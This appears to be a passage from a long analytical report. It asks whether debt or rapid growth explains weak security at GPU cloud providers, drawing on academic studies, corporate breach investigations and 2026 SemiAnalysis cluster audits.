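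Most of the evidence on buyouts comes from companies that sell security services. The consultancy Kroll surveyed 325 leaders of private-equity portfolios and found that 80% of firms had suffered some disruption linked to cybersecurity in the past year, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber risk is becoming a hold-period problem for private equity firms*. Without a similar survey of companies that had not gone through a buyout, this figure cannot be used to measure the effect of debt.

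Thomas Murray (2026) found that venture capital investors and the companies they back had weaker security on average than private equity investors and their companies, judging by what is visible from outside. Venture capital mostly buys shares in young companies, while private equity often buys established ones with borrowed money. If debt were the main problem, one would expect the private equity group to have weaker security. Growth or inexperience fits the result better, but the comparison cannot separate them because young companies tend to be both fast-growing and inexperienced.

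*Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) studied 722 UK firms and found that costlier breaches were more likely to lead to higher security spending, especially when someone outside the firm had discovered the breach. This gives some support to the idea that companies neglect what outsiders can't see. But the result doesn't depend on debt, and a wealthy firm could behave the same way.

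### Applying the results to GPU clouds

Even at face value, the estimated effects of debt on safety are modest. Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate implies that a firm with debts worth 80% of its assets would have an injury rate about 15% higher than one with debts worth 20%, though this comparison extrapolates well beyond ordinary levels of debt. If debt raised the risk of data breaches by the same proportion, a 5.0% yearly chance of a breach would become about 5.8%. Debt might also affect breaches more than injuries, because attackers search for weak points.

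A larger problem with applying these studies to GPU clouds is that most of the firms studied were established businesses, which could use extra cash to catch up on maintenance. A GPU cloud with extra cash will usually buy more chips, which gives it another cluster to deliver by a deadline. Cohn and Wardlaw's result for the tax holiday could therefore reverse for GPU clouds, and more money could lead to more unfinished security work.

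The findings about lenders' power may apply better to GPU clouds, because a company that can easily raise money can still breach a loan covenant by finishing a cluster late. But the typical firm studied by Chatterjee and colleagues had a market value of about $254 million, and the firms' debts averaged a fifth of their assets. Lenders to a large GPU cloud, whose chips lose value quickly and whose customers are still waiting for capacity, have more reason to keep the company building than to force cuts.

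Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose one to two years after debt did. CoreWeave's debt nearly doubled between March and September 2026. If security weakens after a similar delay, the effect might not be visible until 2027 or 2028, too late to appear in the ratings SemiAnalysis published in September 2026.

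## Technology firms whose security failures were traced to fast growth

At four technology companies outside the GPU cloud industry, an official body or the chief executive has said that security did not keep up with growth. Investigations of single companies can sometimes show why a company left a particular job undone, because investigators can read internal records and question staff. Statistical studies rarely show this, though they can show whether indebted or fast-growing firms have more trouble on average.

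| Company | Pace of growth | Main missing controls | Who blamed growth | How it paid for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom (video calls) | From 10 million to 200 million daily participants in about three months | Safe default settings for meetings | Its chief executive, 2020 | Share sales and profits |
| Robinhood Crypto (cryptocurrency trading) | Compliance alerts across the parent group up more than 500% in 2019–2020 | Enough compliance and security staff | New York's financial regulator, 2022 | The parent's venture capital |
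| Equifax (credit reports) | Revenue up about 7% a year from 2005 to 2016, with more than a dozen acquisitions | Prompt patching and working traffic monitoring | Republican staff of a US House committee, 2018 | Profits and moderate borrowing |
| Coupang (online retail, South Korea) | Revenue from $12 billion in 2020 to $30 billion in 2024 | Canceling a departed developer's signing key | South Korea's privacy regulator, 2026 | Venture capital and a share listing |

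Of the four firms, only Equifax borrowed heavily to grow, and it grew the slowest. The other three funded their growth mainly with shareholders' money, so their security failures did not result from lenders pressing them to hurry.

### More users and more alerts

Zoom, the fastest-growing of these firms, apologized to its users in the spring of 2020 for falling short on privacy and security. It said its "sole focus" for several weeks had been coping with the influx of users after the pandemic closed schools and offices. Strangers had been breaking into video calls, which passwords and waiting rooms could have prevented. Chief executive Eric Yuan said "we moved too fast" and that the company should have enforced such settings, according to ITPro's *Zoom CEO admits company "moved too fast" as privacy issues mount*.

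Yuan also explained that Zoom's usual customers were businesses with IT departments to set up the software, while most of the new users had nobody to do that. The same default settings were therefore less safe for the new users. A GPU cloud could have the same problem if it first rented whole clusters to AI labs with their own security engineers and then opened a shared service for small companies.

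But Zoom's rapid growth in 2020 doesn't explain all of its security failures, because some began years earlier. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled its case against Zoom that November, it alleged that the company had overstated its encryption since at least 2016 and had secretly installed software on Mac computers in 2018 that bypassed a browser safeguard. "We moved too fast" is also an easy admission for a chief executive to make, because it makes the failure sound like a side effect of popularity.

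As Robinhood Crypto grew, it "failed to invest the proper resources and attention" in compliance, said Adrienne Harris, New York's superintendent of financial services, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Robinhood Crypto to Pay New York $30M for Cybersecurity, Anti-Laundering Violations* (2022). The case concerned violations of money laundering and cybersecurity rules, not a breach. The regulator had examined the company's conduct from January to September 2019, according to Vicens, Bednar and colleagues (2022), lawyers who summarized the settlement. JD Supra reports that, according to the settlement document, the company employed too few cybersecurity staff despite its growth.

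The law firm Steptoe adds that the shortage of compliance staff lasted through 2019 and 2020, while alerts across all of Robinhood rose by more than 500%. Robinhood Crypto built up a significant backlog of alerts about suspicious transactions and was slow to replace its manual system with an automated one. Engineers who secure GPU clusters by hand would fall behind in the same way if their workload grew as quickly.

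Robinhood Crypto did not admit the allegations, and the public account of its money-laundering controls is much more detailed than the account of its cybersecurity. Still, a shortage of cash probably does not explain the alleged failures. Robinhood raised more than $1 billion from investors in 2020, far more than a larger compliance team would have cost. Either its managers had other priorities or they could not hire quickly enough.

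### Acquisitions at Equifax

In 2017, attackers spent 76 days inside Equifax's systems and stole personal information on 148 million people. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used program for building web applications. A patch had been available for about two months, but Equifax had not installed it on the system they entered.

Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee investigated the Equifax breach for 14 months and reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents. They concluded that the company's "aggressive growth strategy" and accumulation of data had made its IT complex (House Oversight Committee, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, 2018). Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018) summarizes the finding as a failure to modernize security to match that strategy.

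The committee traced the missed patch to the complexity that Equifax's acquisitions created. Each company Equifax bought came with its own systems, which Equifax had to connect to the rest. Former chief information officer Graeme Payne testified that keeping management consistent while building platforms for growth was "a big task", CIO Dive reports. The committee also found that Equifax did not know what software its older systems were running, which a company needs to know to tell which machines need a new patch.

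However, the attackers entered through a system that Equifax had built itself in the 1970s to handle consumers' disputes, not one it had acquired. Payne said Equifax was "lucky" still to employ the original developers. A company that had never bought another could have had the same old system and the same gap in its records. Acquisitions may have taken up time and money that Equifax could have used to replace the system, but that is a weaker link between growth and the breach than the phrase "aggressive growth strategy" implies.

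Another failure at Equifax had even less to do with complexity. The device it used to inspect encrypted traffic for signs of theft needed a valid digital certificate, but the certificate had expired 19 months earlier, so Equifax could not see the data leaving. More than 300 of its certificates had expired, including 79 for monitoring business-critical sites. The committee also blamed unclear lines of authority, which left a gap between writing IT policies and carrying them out.

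A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that Equifax's internal audit in 2015 had counted more than 8,500 known flaws with overdue patches, and that the company never carried out a follow-up audit. This was security debt in the strict sense, because Equifax had a written list of flaws and two years to fix them before its 2017 breach.

Growth of 7% a year is also very slow for a GPU cloud. CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 168% higher than a year earlier, and at that pace it grows by 7% in less than a month. Equifax's trouble came from decades of accumulated systems, which CoreWeave has not had time to build up. The closest parallel would be a GPU cloud that bought several rivals and kept their clusters running on different software.

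### Old signing keys at Coupang and Microsoft

A website's login system uses a secret signing key to produce the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Anyone with a copy of the key can forge a pass for any account, so companies should replace the key when someone who could have copied it leaves.

Coupang did not immediately cancel the key of a developer who had designed parts of its login system and left in December 2024, according to Claims Journal (2026). The former employee used the key to reach the data of about 37.5 million people, including some who were not Coupang members. The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine* reports that Coupang's key storage also displayed signing keys in readable form to staff who did not need them. Coupang's systems detected abnormal traffic, but the company did not recognize the attack until customers complained about a threatening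 email from the intruder.

Song Kyung-hee, who chairs South Korea's privacy regulator, said Coupang had grown rapidly by using customer data while its protection systems "failed to keep pace" (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*). She clearly blamed growth, but the regulator's detailed findings do not show how growth led to the missing control. Canceling a key takes little staff time, and by 2025 Coupang's revenue was growing by less than 20% a year. Its years of faster growth might have left it with uncorrected bad habits, but it might equally have been careless however fast it grew.

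The evidence that could settle this question may be incomplete. After the regulator ordered Coupang to preserve evidence, the company manually deleted about five months of app access logs, according to Digital Today, and the regulator treated the deletion as intentional obstruction. Coupang says it regrets the ruling and hopes legal proceedings will establish the facts.

Microsoft made a similar mistake despite having far more money and experience. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its review of the attack in April 2024.

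Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether after one replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021. It did not build an automatic alert for keys that were too old. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government email too. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft, which could not determine how the hackers had obtained the key.

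The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that the company had given security investment and risk management too low a priority. Microsoft made a profit of $72 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2023, so it had enough money for security. It also had long experience with the issue, since Bill Gates had ordered the whole company in 2002 to put security ahead of new features.

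Microsoft's case shows that neither debt nor inexperience is necessary for a company to seriously neglect security, though one rich company with bad security does not rule out that debt makes such failures more common. The case is less useful for judging whether neglect also happens without fast growth, because Microsoft's Azure cloud was growing by almost 30% a year. The board also criticized Microsoft for letting a laptop from a newly acquired company onto its network without noticing that hackers had compromised it.

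The outage helps explain why Microsoft put off replacing the key. The work would have cost almost nothing in wages, but doing it by hand could have interrupted the service for millions of customers. A GPU cloud manager faces much the same choice when a repair means taking rented machines offline. Microsoft could have avoided this choice by automating the replacement, as other large cloud companies had already done.

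### Verkada's known gaps

Verkada, which sells internet-connected security cameras, does not belong with the four cases in the table, because neither the company nor the U.S. Department of Justice, in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), attributed its security failures to growth. The company did grow quickly. It was founded in 2016 with venture capital from Sequoia and others, according to SiliconANGLE (2021), and its revenue rose from about $37 million in 2019 to $90 million in 2020, according to the complaint.

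The complaint against Verkada gives dates for when the company learned of its security weaknesses. In December 2020, an intruder took over a server on which an employee had not restored the original security settings. Verkada did not notice until Amazon, its cloud provider, alerted it more than two weeks later. The firm that analyzed the incident found weak login controls, misconfigured servers and no central logging. In February 2021, a consultant conducting a wider review reported several critical gaps.

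On March 8 another intruder got in through a customer support server, after Verkada had failed to take proper precautions during a scheduled update. The intruder could watch through more than 150,000 cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and prisons. Verkada learned of the break-in when a journalist called.

The Justice Department alleges that cheap, well-known measures would have prevented Verkada's March breach or reduced the harm, including training engineers to make updates safely, limiting who had full access, and scanning the company's code for exposed passwords. If that is right, a lack of money did not keep Verkada from taking them. But the March breach came only about three months after the December attack and a few weeks after the consultant's report. Even a company that started at once could hardly have closed some of the gaps in that time.

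A week after the breach, Kaliszan (2021) announced in *A note from our CEO, Filip Kaliszan* that security, trust and privacy were now the engineers' top priority and that the company would hire security engineers before other technical staff. This implies that other work had come first. Kaliszan does not say what that work was, but the company's revenue had more than doubled in a year, so it was probably developing new products and finding new customers.

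### Companies under debt or private-equity pressure

SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, had heavy debt and private-equity owners. Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo bought it in 2016, partly with borrowed money, and kept control after it went public in 2018. At the end of 2019, it owed about $1.9 billion, roughly twice its yearly revenue. In 2020, Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in its software updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates.

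The New York Times reported in January 2021 that SolarWinds had cut costs throughout the business and had avoided common security practices because they were expensive. Critics make the same claim about debt and security at GPU clouds, but in SolarWinds's case it rests on press reporting and employees' accounts. No official investigation has found that the company's loans or owners caused the breach. SolarWinds was also very profitable before interest, so if it did save money on security, it may have done so to raise its profits rather than because it was short of cash.

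In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024. The main surviving claim concerned a security statement on the company's website that the SEC alleged was false. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case for good. The case ended without a finding that SolarWinds had deceived investors, and it did not address whether debt weakened security.

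PowerSchool, which stores student records for schools, suffered a breach in December 2024, less than three months after the private-equity firm Bain Capital completed its $5.6 billion purchase of the company. An intruder used a stolen password to enter a customer support site that did not require a second proof of identity, and took data on tens of millions of students and teachers. Plaintiffs have sued both PowerSchool and Bain, but their allegations have not been proven.

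The buyout is hard to blame because the weak login predated Bain's ownership. The security company CrowdStrike found that someone had used the same stolen login in August and September 2024, before the purchase closed. However, two other private-equity firms already controlled PowerSchool then, and managers could have cut costs in preparation for the sale. To show that they did, plaintiffs would need budgets and staffing records from before and after the deal.

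Comparing Equifax with its rivals is a better test of whether debt leads companies to neglect security, because all three large US credit bureaus received the same public warning about a flaw in Apache Struts in March 2017. The Senate subcommittee found that TransUnion and Experian had moved quickly to protect themselves. Both kept an inventory of their systems, and both scanned for flaws more often than Equifax did.

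TransUnion also had more debt relative to its revenue. After private-equity buyouts, it owed about $2.4 billion at the end of 2016, on yearly revenue of $1.7 billion, while Equifax owed about $2.7 billion on revenue of $3.1 billion. If debt were the main reason for slow patching, TransUnion should have done worse than Equifax. Three companies are too few to show that debt does no harm, and the subcommittee relied partly on the rivals' own accounts. But the companies had very similar businesses and faced a similar task, so comparing them is more informative than looking at another breached company alone.

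### The missing companies

The four companies in the table are a poor sample for estimating how dangerous growth is, because they were selected for having both grown fast and had security failures. Suppose 300 of 1,000 technology companies are growing fast, and that 5% of those 300 and 5% of the rest suffer a serious breach in a given year. That makes 15 breaches at fast-growing companies and 35 at the others. Someone could find four examples among those 15 even though growth had no effect on the breach rate.

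Now suppose that growth triples the risk, so that 45 of the 300 fast-growing companies suffer a breach. The same four stories would still be available, but the breach rate would be 15% for fast-growing companies and 5% for the others, instead of 5% for both groups. To calculate these rates, a researcher would have to count the fast-growing companies that had no breach, and official reports don't cover those companies.

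Investigators also examine only companies that have had a breach, where they usually find overdue security work. They would probably find some at companies without a breach too, given how common Veracode found year-old flaws to be. It is hard to judge how unusual the 8,500 flaws at Equifax were without knowing how many an audit would have found at an ordinary company of that size.

Hindsight also makes a postponed patch look like an obvious mistake once someone has exploited the flaw, even though it may have been one of thousands at the time. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those told the real outcome rated it as more likely, and mostly did not realize that knowing it had influenced them.

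The people who assign blame have reasons to prefer some causes over others. A regulator about to impose a record fine has reason to stress negligence. Yuan could call Zoom's failures the result of helping people in a crisis. The House staff's report named growth, old systems, weak management and expired certificates, and news coverage then put growth first. These explanations may be right, but they don't independently measure how much growth contributed.

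The cases are more convincing where the record shows each step from growth to security failure. Robinhood Crypto's alerts multiplied without a similar increase in staff, and a backlog formed. Zoom gained huge numbers of customers without IT departments but kept the same default settings. For Coupang, the public record contains a missing control and a general statement about growth, but little evidence linking the two.

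A further test would be to track one company's overdue security repairs over time. If growth weakens security, they should pile up in the quarters when the company adds the most customers and shrink when growth slows. Coupang's key remained valid after the company's fastest growth was over, which suggests that old lapses may not get fixed just because growth slows.

### How long repair took

Zoom fixed the easiest faults first. On April 1, 2020, it stopped work on new features for 90 days and moved its engineers to security and privacy. Within a week, it had set up a council of security chiefs from other companies and hired Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as an adviser (Zoom, 2020). It also turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default. Usage kept rising, and Zoom told shareholders that it had passed 300 million daily participants in April. True end-to-end encryption, which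 keeps even Zoom from seeing a call, took until October.

So a company can catch up on security while it is still growing, if its managers are willing to stop other work. The pause cost Zoom little because existing customers kept paying while its engineers stopped building new features. A GPU cloud grows by opening new clusters, and delaying one cluster of 10,000 GPUs by 90 days would lose $54 million in rent, at the $600,000 a day used earlier. The company could pause new software features and keep opening clusters, but that would help only if the same engineers worked on both features and security.

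Verkada planned to finish its repairs in 100 days, by late June 2021. In July an outside assessor found a flaw that let attackers retrieve other organizations' video, according to the Justice Department's complaint. In a GPU cloud, that would be a failure of tenant isolation. Verkada obtained a SOC 2 Type I report in 2021, a Type II report in 2022 and ISO 27001 certification in 2024, according to Duo Security. Its revenue reached $73 million in the first half of 2021, well over half the previous year's total, so customers did not leave in large numbers. Its settlement with the FTC required it to set up a comprehensive security program because of the security failures, but the $2.95 million penalty was for unwanted marketing emails.

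Equifax took far longer. In *Written Testimony of Mark W. Begor*, Begor (2023), who became chief executive after the breach, told the Senate that he had spent five years building a "New Equifax". At the start of 2025, more than seven years after the breach, about 85% of revenue came from systems on the new cloud platform, according to Equifax (2025). The company had closed old systems and ten more data centers that year, which it said reduced spending by $300 million. Part of the project would have been worth doing even without a breach.

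By the spring of 2019, the breach had cost Equifax about $1.4 billion, including spending on new security technology, or around 40% of a year's revenue. In July 2019 it agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims by regulators and consumers. The business still recovered and later grew much larger than it was in 2017, partly because most of the people whose data it lost were not its customers and couldn't take their credit records elsewhere. An AI lab, by contrast, can move its work to another cloud when its contract ends.

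The regulator fined Coupang 1.4% of its 2025 revenue, by a Reuters calculation in China Daily (2026). About two thirds of the fine, or $277 million, was for the data leak, and the rest was for collecting data without consent. Coupang also offered customers vouchers with a face value of about $1.2 billion, although not everyone will use them. Eom and Kang report that the company's shares fell about 35% between the start of 2026 and the June ruling, and that it expected the vouchers to slow its revenue growth.

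Robinhood Crypto paid much less, $30 million, and had to hire an independent consultant to check its repairs for 18 months. How much it saved by not hiring in 2019 and 2020 is unknown, but 50 extra employees at $200,000 a year each would have cost $20 million over those two years, so even with hindsight the delay was not a very expensive mistake. A manager who thought the company could face a penalty of that size, but nothing worse, might have made the same choice again.

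## What security tests and breaches at GPU clouds show

The testing that SemiAnalysis did for its ratings is the closest thing GPU clouds have had to the Equifax investigation. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters at 25 providers in depth, and looked more briefly at many services that rent out single machines. In earlier rounds they had mostly checked whether the software was up to date. This time they did full security audits, free of charge, and told every provider what they had found.

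The testers compared the software on each cluster with the minimum versions in public security bulletins, checked the settings, and asked providers and their customers how the systems were designed. They did not invent any new attacks. Anyone who followed the bulletins, including the providers' own engineers, could have found many of the same faults.

### Old software

One of the faults was in Nvidia software that lets containers use a server's GPUs. It allowed a customer's program to break out of its container and take control of the machine underneath. Nvidia published a fix in 2025, but in 2026 the testers could still break out at more than one provider. Those companies ran each container inside a virtual machine, which is a stronger partition, so the testers gained control of only the virtual machine. Nanos and colleagues consider platforms that separate customers only by containers much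 less secure, because nothing else keeps an escaped program away from other customers.

The testers give four version checks as an example, covering Nvidia's CUDA software, two programs that run containers, and network card firmware. A provider with a Bronze rating failed all four, while Microsoft's Azure passed them. But Azure failed the driver check mentioned earlier, and its results differed considerably between the two environments the testers tried.

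One missed check is weak evidence of neglect, because SemiAnalysis updates its minimum versions every day and many providers patch once a month. If a provider patches every 30 days, and each of four programs gets a security fix every 60 days, at unrelated times, at least one program will be out of date about 60% of the time and all four about 1% of the time. The Bronze provider's result therefore suggests something worse than monthly patching, although there would be about a one in three chance of finding at least one such case among 32 clusters even if all the providers patched monthly.

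The evidence is mixed on whether new flaws rose enough to excuse the delays. Nanos and colleagues counted the published flaws in five programs that clusters depend on, including Nvidia's driver and Kubernetes, and by August had found no clear rise. They did find a surge across all of Nvidia's and AMD's AI software, so some operators may have had more to patch than before. Patching in a hurry is also risky. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, blame bungled upgrades for several outages that autumn. A provider that waits a week to test a patch may be acting sensibly, but the need for testing doesn't explain a delay of a year.

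### Weak walls between customers

Two of the network faults concerned the InfiniBand keys described earlier. At one provider, the testers' machines were in their own new partition, but the default partition was still active. The testers could list 532 machine names and network endpoints, and some of the names identified other customers. They stopped the test there and told the provider what to change.

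Elsewhere, the testers found management controllers that customers could reach, ordinary networks with no separation between customers, and storage servers that did not enforce their own permissions. Most of these faults exposed information about other customers rather than their files, but an intruder could use a list of names and machines to choose targets.

The most serious case was the provider that used vCluster against its maker's advice. Nanos and colleagues found three possible routes from their account to other customers' machines. Each route combined faults that might have seemed minor alone, including shared servers, old software and missing network rules. They built a working demonstration of one route in an afternoon and tested it on a second account of their own. One of the provider's customers was a well-known company that sold the public access to AI models, so that company's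 users were at risk too.

### Shared monitoring and used machines

Another provider gave its customers dashboards showing how their machines were performing. The testers' dashboard also showed someone else's machine. After reporting this, the testers found that the provider separated customers' data only in what the dashboard displayed. The credential behind their dashboard could read every customer's logs and measurements.

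Those records included how busy each GPU was, how much storage was in use, and project names. They also covered a reseller's customers, who may not have known which company ran their machines. These records are less sensitive than a model itself, but a rival could learn a good deal from an AI company's project names and when it runs those projects.

Some providers also passed machines from one customer to the next without a fresh installation, which Nanos and colleagues attribute to a lack of automation. At the rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour used earlier, a server with eight GPUs earns $20 an hour, so a two-hour reinstallation costs roughly $40 in lost rent, or $50,000 for 1,250 servers (10,000 GPUs). A provider with good software can clean a whole cluster overnight. If an engineer on $150 an hour had to spend those two hours on each server instead, the labor would cost another $375,000 and take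 2,500 hours, more than a year of one engineer's time.

### Whose data, and how long the repairs took

Across the tests, the testers could reach information about banks, telecommunications companies, universities, research institutions, AI labs and the national intelligence agency mentioned earlier. Nanos and colleagues do not report that anyone else used the same openings. This is only mildly reassuring, because a provider that missed such faults might also have missed an intruder.

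Providers were under threat of exposure when they made the repairs described earlier, which took between a week and a few months. SemiAnalysis gave every provider 90 days, and none missed the deadline, though in some cases the testers relied on written confirmation instead of checking the repair themselves. When a provider was slow or hostile, the testers alerted its current and prospective customers and its investors.

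In April 2026, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about machines the testers had been able to see. The team said the sentence could damage the brand and that engineers had corrected the network keys by the end of 2025. The test had ended that November, so if the team is right, the company fixed the problem within two months once someone pointed it out. That fits ignorance of the problem better than a shortage of money or staff.

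### Sorting the faults by cause

The providers' explanations and the nature of the faults give some clues to their causes, but few are conclusive.

| Fault | Best clue | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fix from 2025 still missing in 2026 | Nvidia had announced it publicly | Postponement, or nobody following the bulletins |
| Missing management key on an InfiniBand network | The provider blamed a rush | Haste |
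| Partition error on the same cluster | It stopped the testers' own machines from communicating | Haste or ignorance |
| One provider key that opened every server in that cluster | The provider confirmed that it sets up clusters this way | A design choice |
| Customers sharing servers under vCluster | The software's maker advised against it | Ignorance, or saving on servers |
| One credential for everyone's monitoring data | Separation existed only on the screen | Inexperienced design |
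| No fresh installation between customers | The provider lacked automation | Inexperience, or growth that outran the engineers |

The missing 2025 fix is security debt in the strict sense, because anyone who ran the software could have foreseen the need to install it. Whether it also meets Veracode's one-year threshold depends on the month of each test. The two-year-old software at the vCluster provider easily meets it. But classifying these cases as security debt doesn't establish their cause, because a provider could be running an old version either because it postponed the update or because it didn't know about it.

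The missing key is the most direct evidence that deadline pressure leads to the kind of shortcut critics suspect. The provider itself told the testers that the cluster had not completed its commissioning, and that it had left out the key in the rush to give them the machines.

The admission is limited evidence of financial pressure, however, because the provider was rushing to supply a reviewer and did not mention a loan, a contract penalty or a paying customer. The provider may also have blamed haste because that was less embarrassing than admitting it did not know the key existed. Haste may explain one fault on the cluster, but not the use of one key for every server, which was the provider's normal setup.

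Most of the serious faults were design faults. Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake immediately exposes another customer's data. Companies usually make such design decisions before they sign a contract, so the pressure to hand over a cluster does not explain most of these faults well. Cost could still be a factor where customers share servers. A company that has to rebuild its network while customers are using it may also postpone the repair for the reasons critics give, even if ignorance caused the original mistake.

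### What the September ratings measure

In September 2026, Nanos and colleagues published the ratings based on this round of testing. They reviewed 77 of the 323 providers they track and gave 19 a medal (Bronze or better). Another 15 received a "Participation Ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. In the previous round, 37 of 85 providers earned medals, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews*. The share of reviewed providers with medals fell from 44% to 25%, but SemiAnalysis had raised its standards, so the fall does not mean that providers got worse.

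The next table shows some of the ratings alongside the companies' main sources of money. The earlier ratings come from the previous edition by SemiAnalysis.

| Provider | Late 2025 | September 2026 | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Platinum | Platinum | Loans, bonds and customer prepayments |
| Nebius | Gold | Platinum | Convertible notes, shares and prepayments |
| Oracle | Gold | Gold | Its older business and heavy borrowing |
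| Google | Silver | Gold | Mostly profits from other businesses |
| Microsoft Azure | Gold | Silver | Mostly profits from other businesses |
| Crusoe | Gold | Bronze | Private investors and loans |

These companies' ratings do not track their debt. CoreWeave has the heaviest interest burden and a top rating, while Microsoft, with more cash than it needs, dropped a tier. Nebius raised several billion dollars in convertible notes in 2025, and its rating then rose. Fast growth does not seem to have hurt Nebius's rating either. Scott (2026) reports in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* that Nebius's AI cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times what it had been a year earlier.

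But these are overall grades, and security is only one of SemiAnalysis's ten criteria, which also include storage, price, partnerships and availability. If all ten counted equally, a provider that scored 9 out of 10 on everything else and 3 on security would still average 8.4. The ratings are also relative, so a provider can lose a medal because its rivals improved.

Nebius's promotion out of the Gold tier shows that a rating may have little to do with security. The testers deliberately caused a fault in one of its racks of Nvidia chips. The system detected it immediately and restored the affected server in 8 hours and 40 minutes, without help from staff. Scott attributes the promotion to this recovery. Nanos and colleagues also cite the high prices Nebius can charge and its business decisions as reasons.

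Reliability and security do overlap. Nanos and colleagues report that the best providers install patches with the same system they use to set up new clusters. A company that can rebuild a broken server automatically can therefore probably update a healthy one more easily. This makes a high rating mild evidence of good security, but it doesn't guarantee even basic upkeep, since Azure did not pass the driver check while it still held a Gold rating.

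Nebius may soon provide a better test of whether pressure to build quickly weakens security. Scott reports that a problem with temporary generators at its New Jersey site has delayed part of its Microsoft rollout into 2027. If the company hurries to catch up, the clusters it delivers next year will have been built under more pressure than those its Platinum rating was based on.

### The breaches at Fireworks

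Criminals broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. Companies pay Fireworks to run AI models on text they send it. Fireworks depends on outside clouds for its GPUs, according to Sacra's *Fireworks Cloud GPU Dependency*, so it is a customer of the companies examined here, not one of them.

Fireworks AI discovered the first breach on October 6. Intruders had used internal company credentials to enter customers' accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). They reached account and billing information and, for a limited number of customers, datasets, unfinished models, and the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves. Uber was among the victims. Breach notices in three US states show that at least 7,870 people were affected, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber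 drivers* (2026).

The attackers got into Fireworks using internal credentials. Fireworks attributes the attack to a financially motivated group, but its notice, as described in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), does not explain how the group obtained the credentials. An employee could have fallen for a fake login page, which can happen even at a company with an excellent security team, or the company could have left a key where outsiders could find it.

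The second breach is more relevant to GPU clouds because it began at a cloud provider. On October 23, criminals attacked an outside provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program. They gained access to tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Claims Journal story.

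Here a weakness at a cloud provider apparently harmed its customer and then that customer's own customers, including the software company Notion. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers in the Fireworks breaches accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be traced to a particular user. Notion learned that its customers' data might be involved on November 6, nearly two weeks after the second attack.

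Fireworks did not name the cloud provider. It could be an indebted newcomer or a hyperscaler, so the breach isn't evidence for or against any explanation of weak security at GPU clouds. Fireworks may also be partly responsible, because it kept customer data on machines meant for development.

Fireworks grew fast and had plenty of money. By August 2026 it was four years old and had 304 employees and $1.8 billion in funding, according to Bordeaux, a fellow at Contrary Research. It had more than 10,000 customers, or over 30 per employee. Investors valued the company at $17.5 billion in July. A shortage of cash is therefore unlikely to explain its security problems. Rapid growth is a more plausible explanation, but neither the company nor an investigator has linked the problems to it.

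### Lightning AI and the rise in attacks

Even less is known about the breach at Lightning AI. Nanos and colleagues list it among companies breached in the weeks before November 30, 2026, but don't give a cause or say what the attackers took. Lightning AI is best known for PyTorch Lightning, a free software package for training models. It also rents out computing, and in January 2026 it merged with Voltage Park, the provider with a nonprofit backer. This makes it closer to a GPU cloud provider than Fireworks is. But it also has a large software business, and the attackers may not have reached its clusters.

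This incident is separate from an earlier one at the same company, though the two are easy to confuse. In April 2026, Lightning AI disclosed that someone had compromised certain versions of PyTorch Lightning on the site from which developers download it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the problem 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The altered package endangered people who installed it, on whatever machines they used. The problem was not necessarily connected to tenant isolation or to how a GPU cloud maintains its servers.

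Tests by the security company Dragos suggest wider security problems among companies that sell access to AI models. Between July and November, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Each prompt contained a unique web address and login details as bait. Outsiders later visited the addresses and used the logins. Dragos reports evidence that some providers were compromised, but also that some companies mishandled prompts without any break-in. Many of these services run on rented GPUs, and a leaked prompt doesn't show whether the service or the GPU provider was at fault.

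A run of breaches in one autumn may also have more to do with the attackers than with the companies' defenses. If attacks doubled while defenses stayed the same, breaches would rise even at companies with no debt and no growth. Criminals now steal access to AI models and resell it, which Google's security researchers call LLMjacking. Greig reports that the researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. Nanos and colleagues write that Anthropic's efforts to stop rivals from training on its models' answers have made neoclouds and inference providers targets.

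### What the testers saw, and what they sell

The 25 providers are not a random sample, because they agreed to lend SemiAnalysis a cluster and companies with the most to hide probably did not. They also knew that testers were coming. Both facts suggest that security in the rest of the industry is worse than these results. However, Nanos and colleagues describe the most alarming cases without saying how many providers had each fault, so the headline claim about "most" neoclouds is hard to check.

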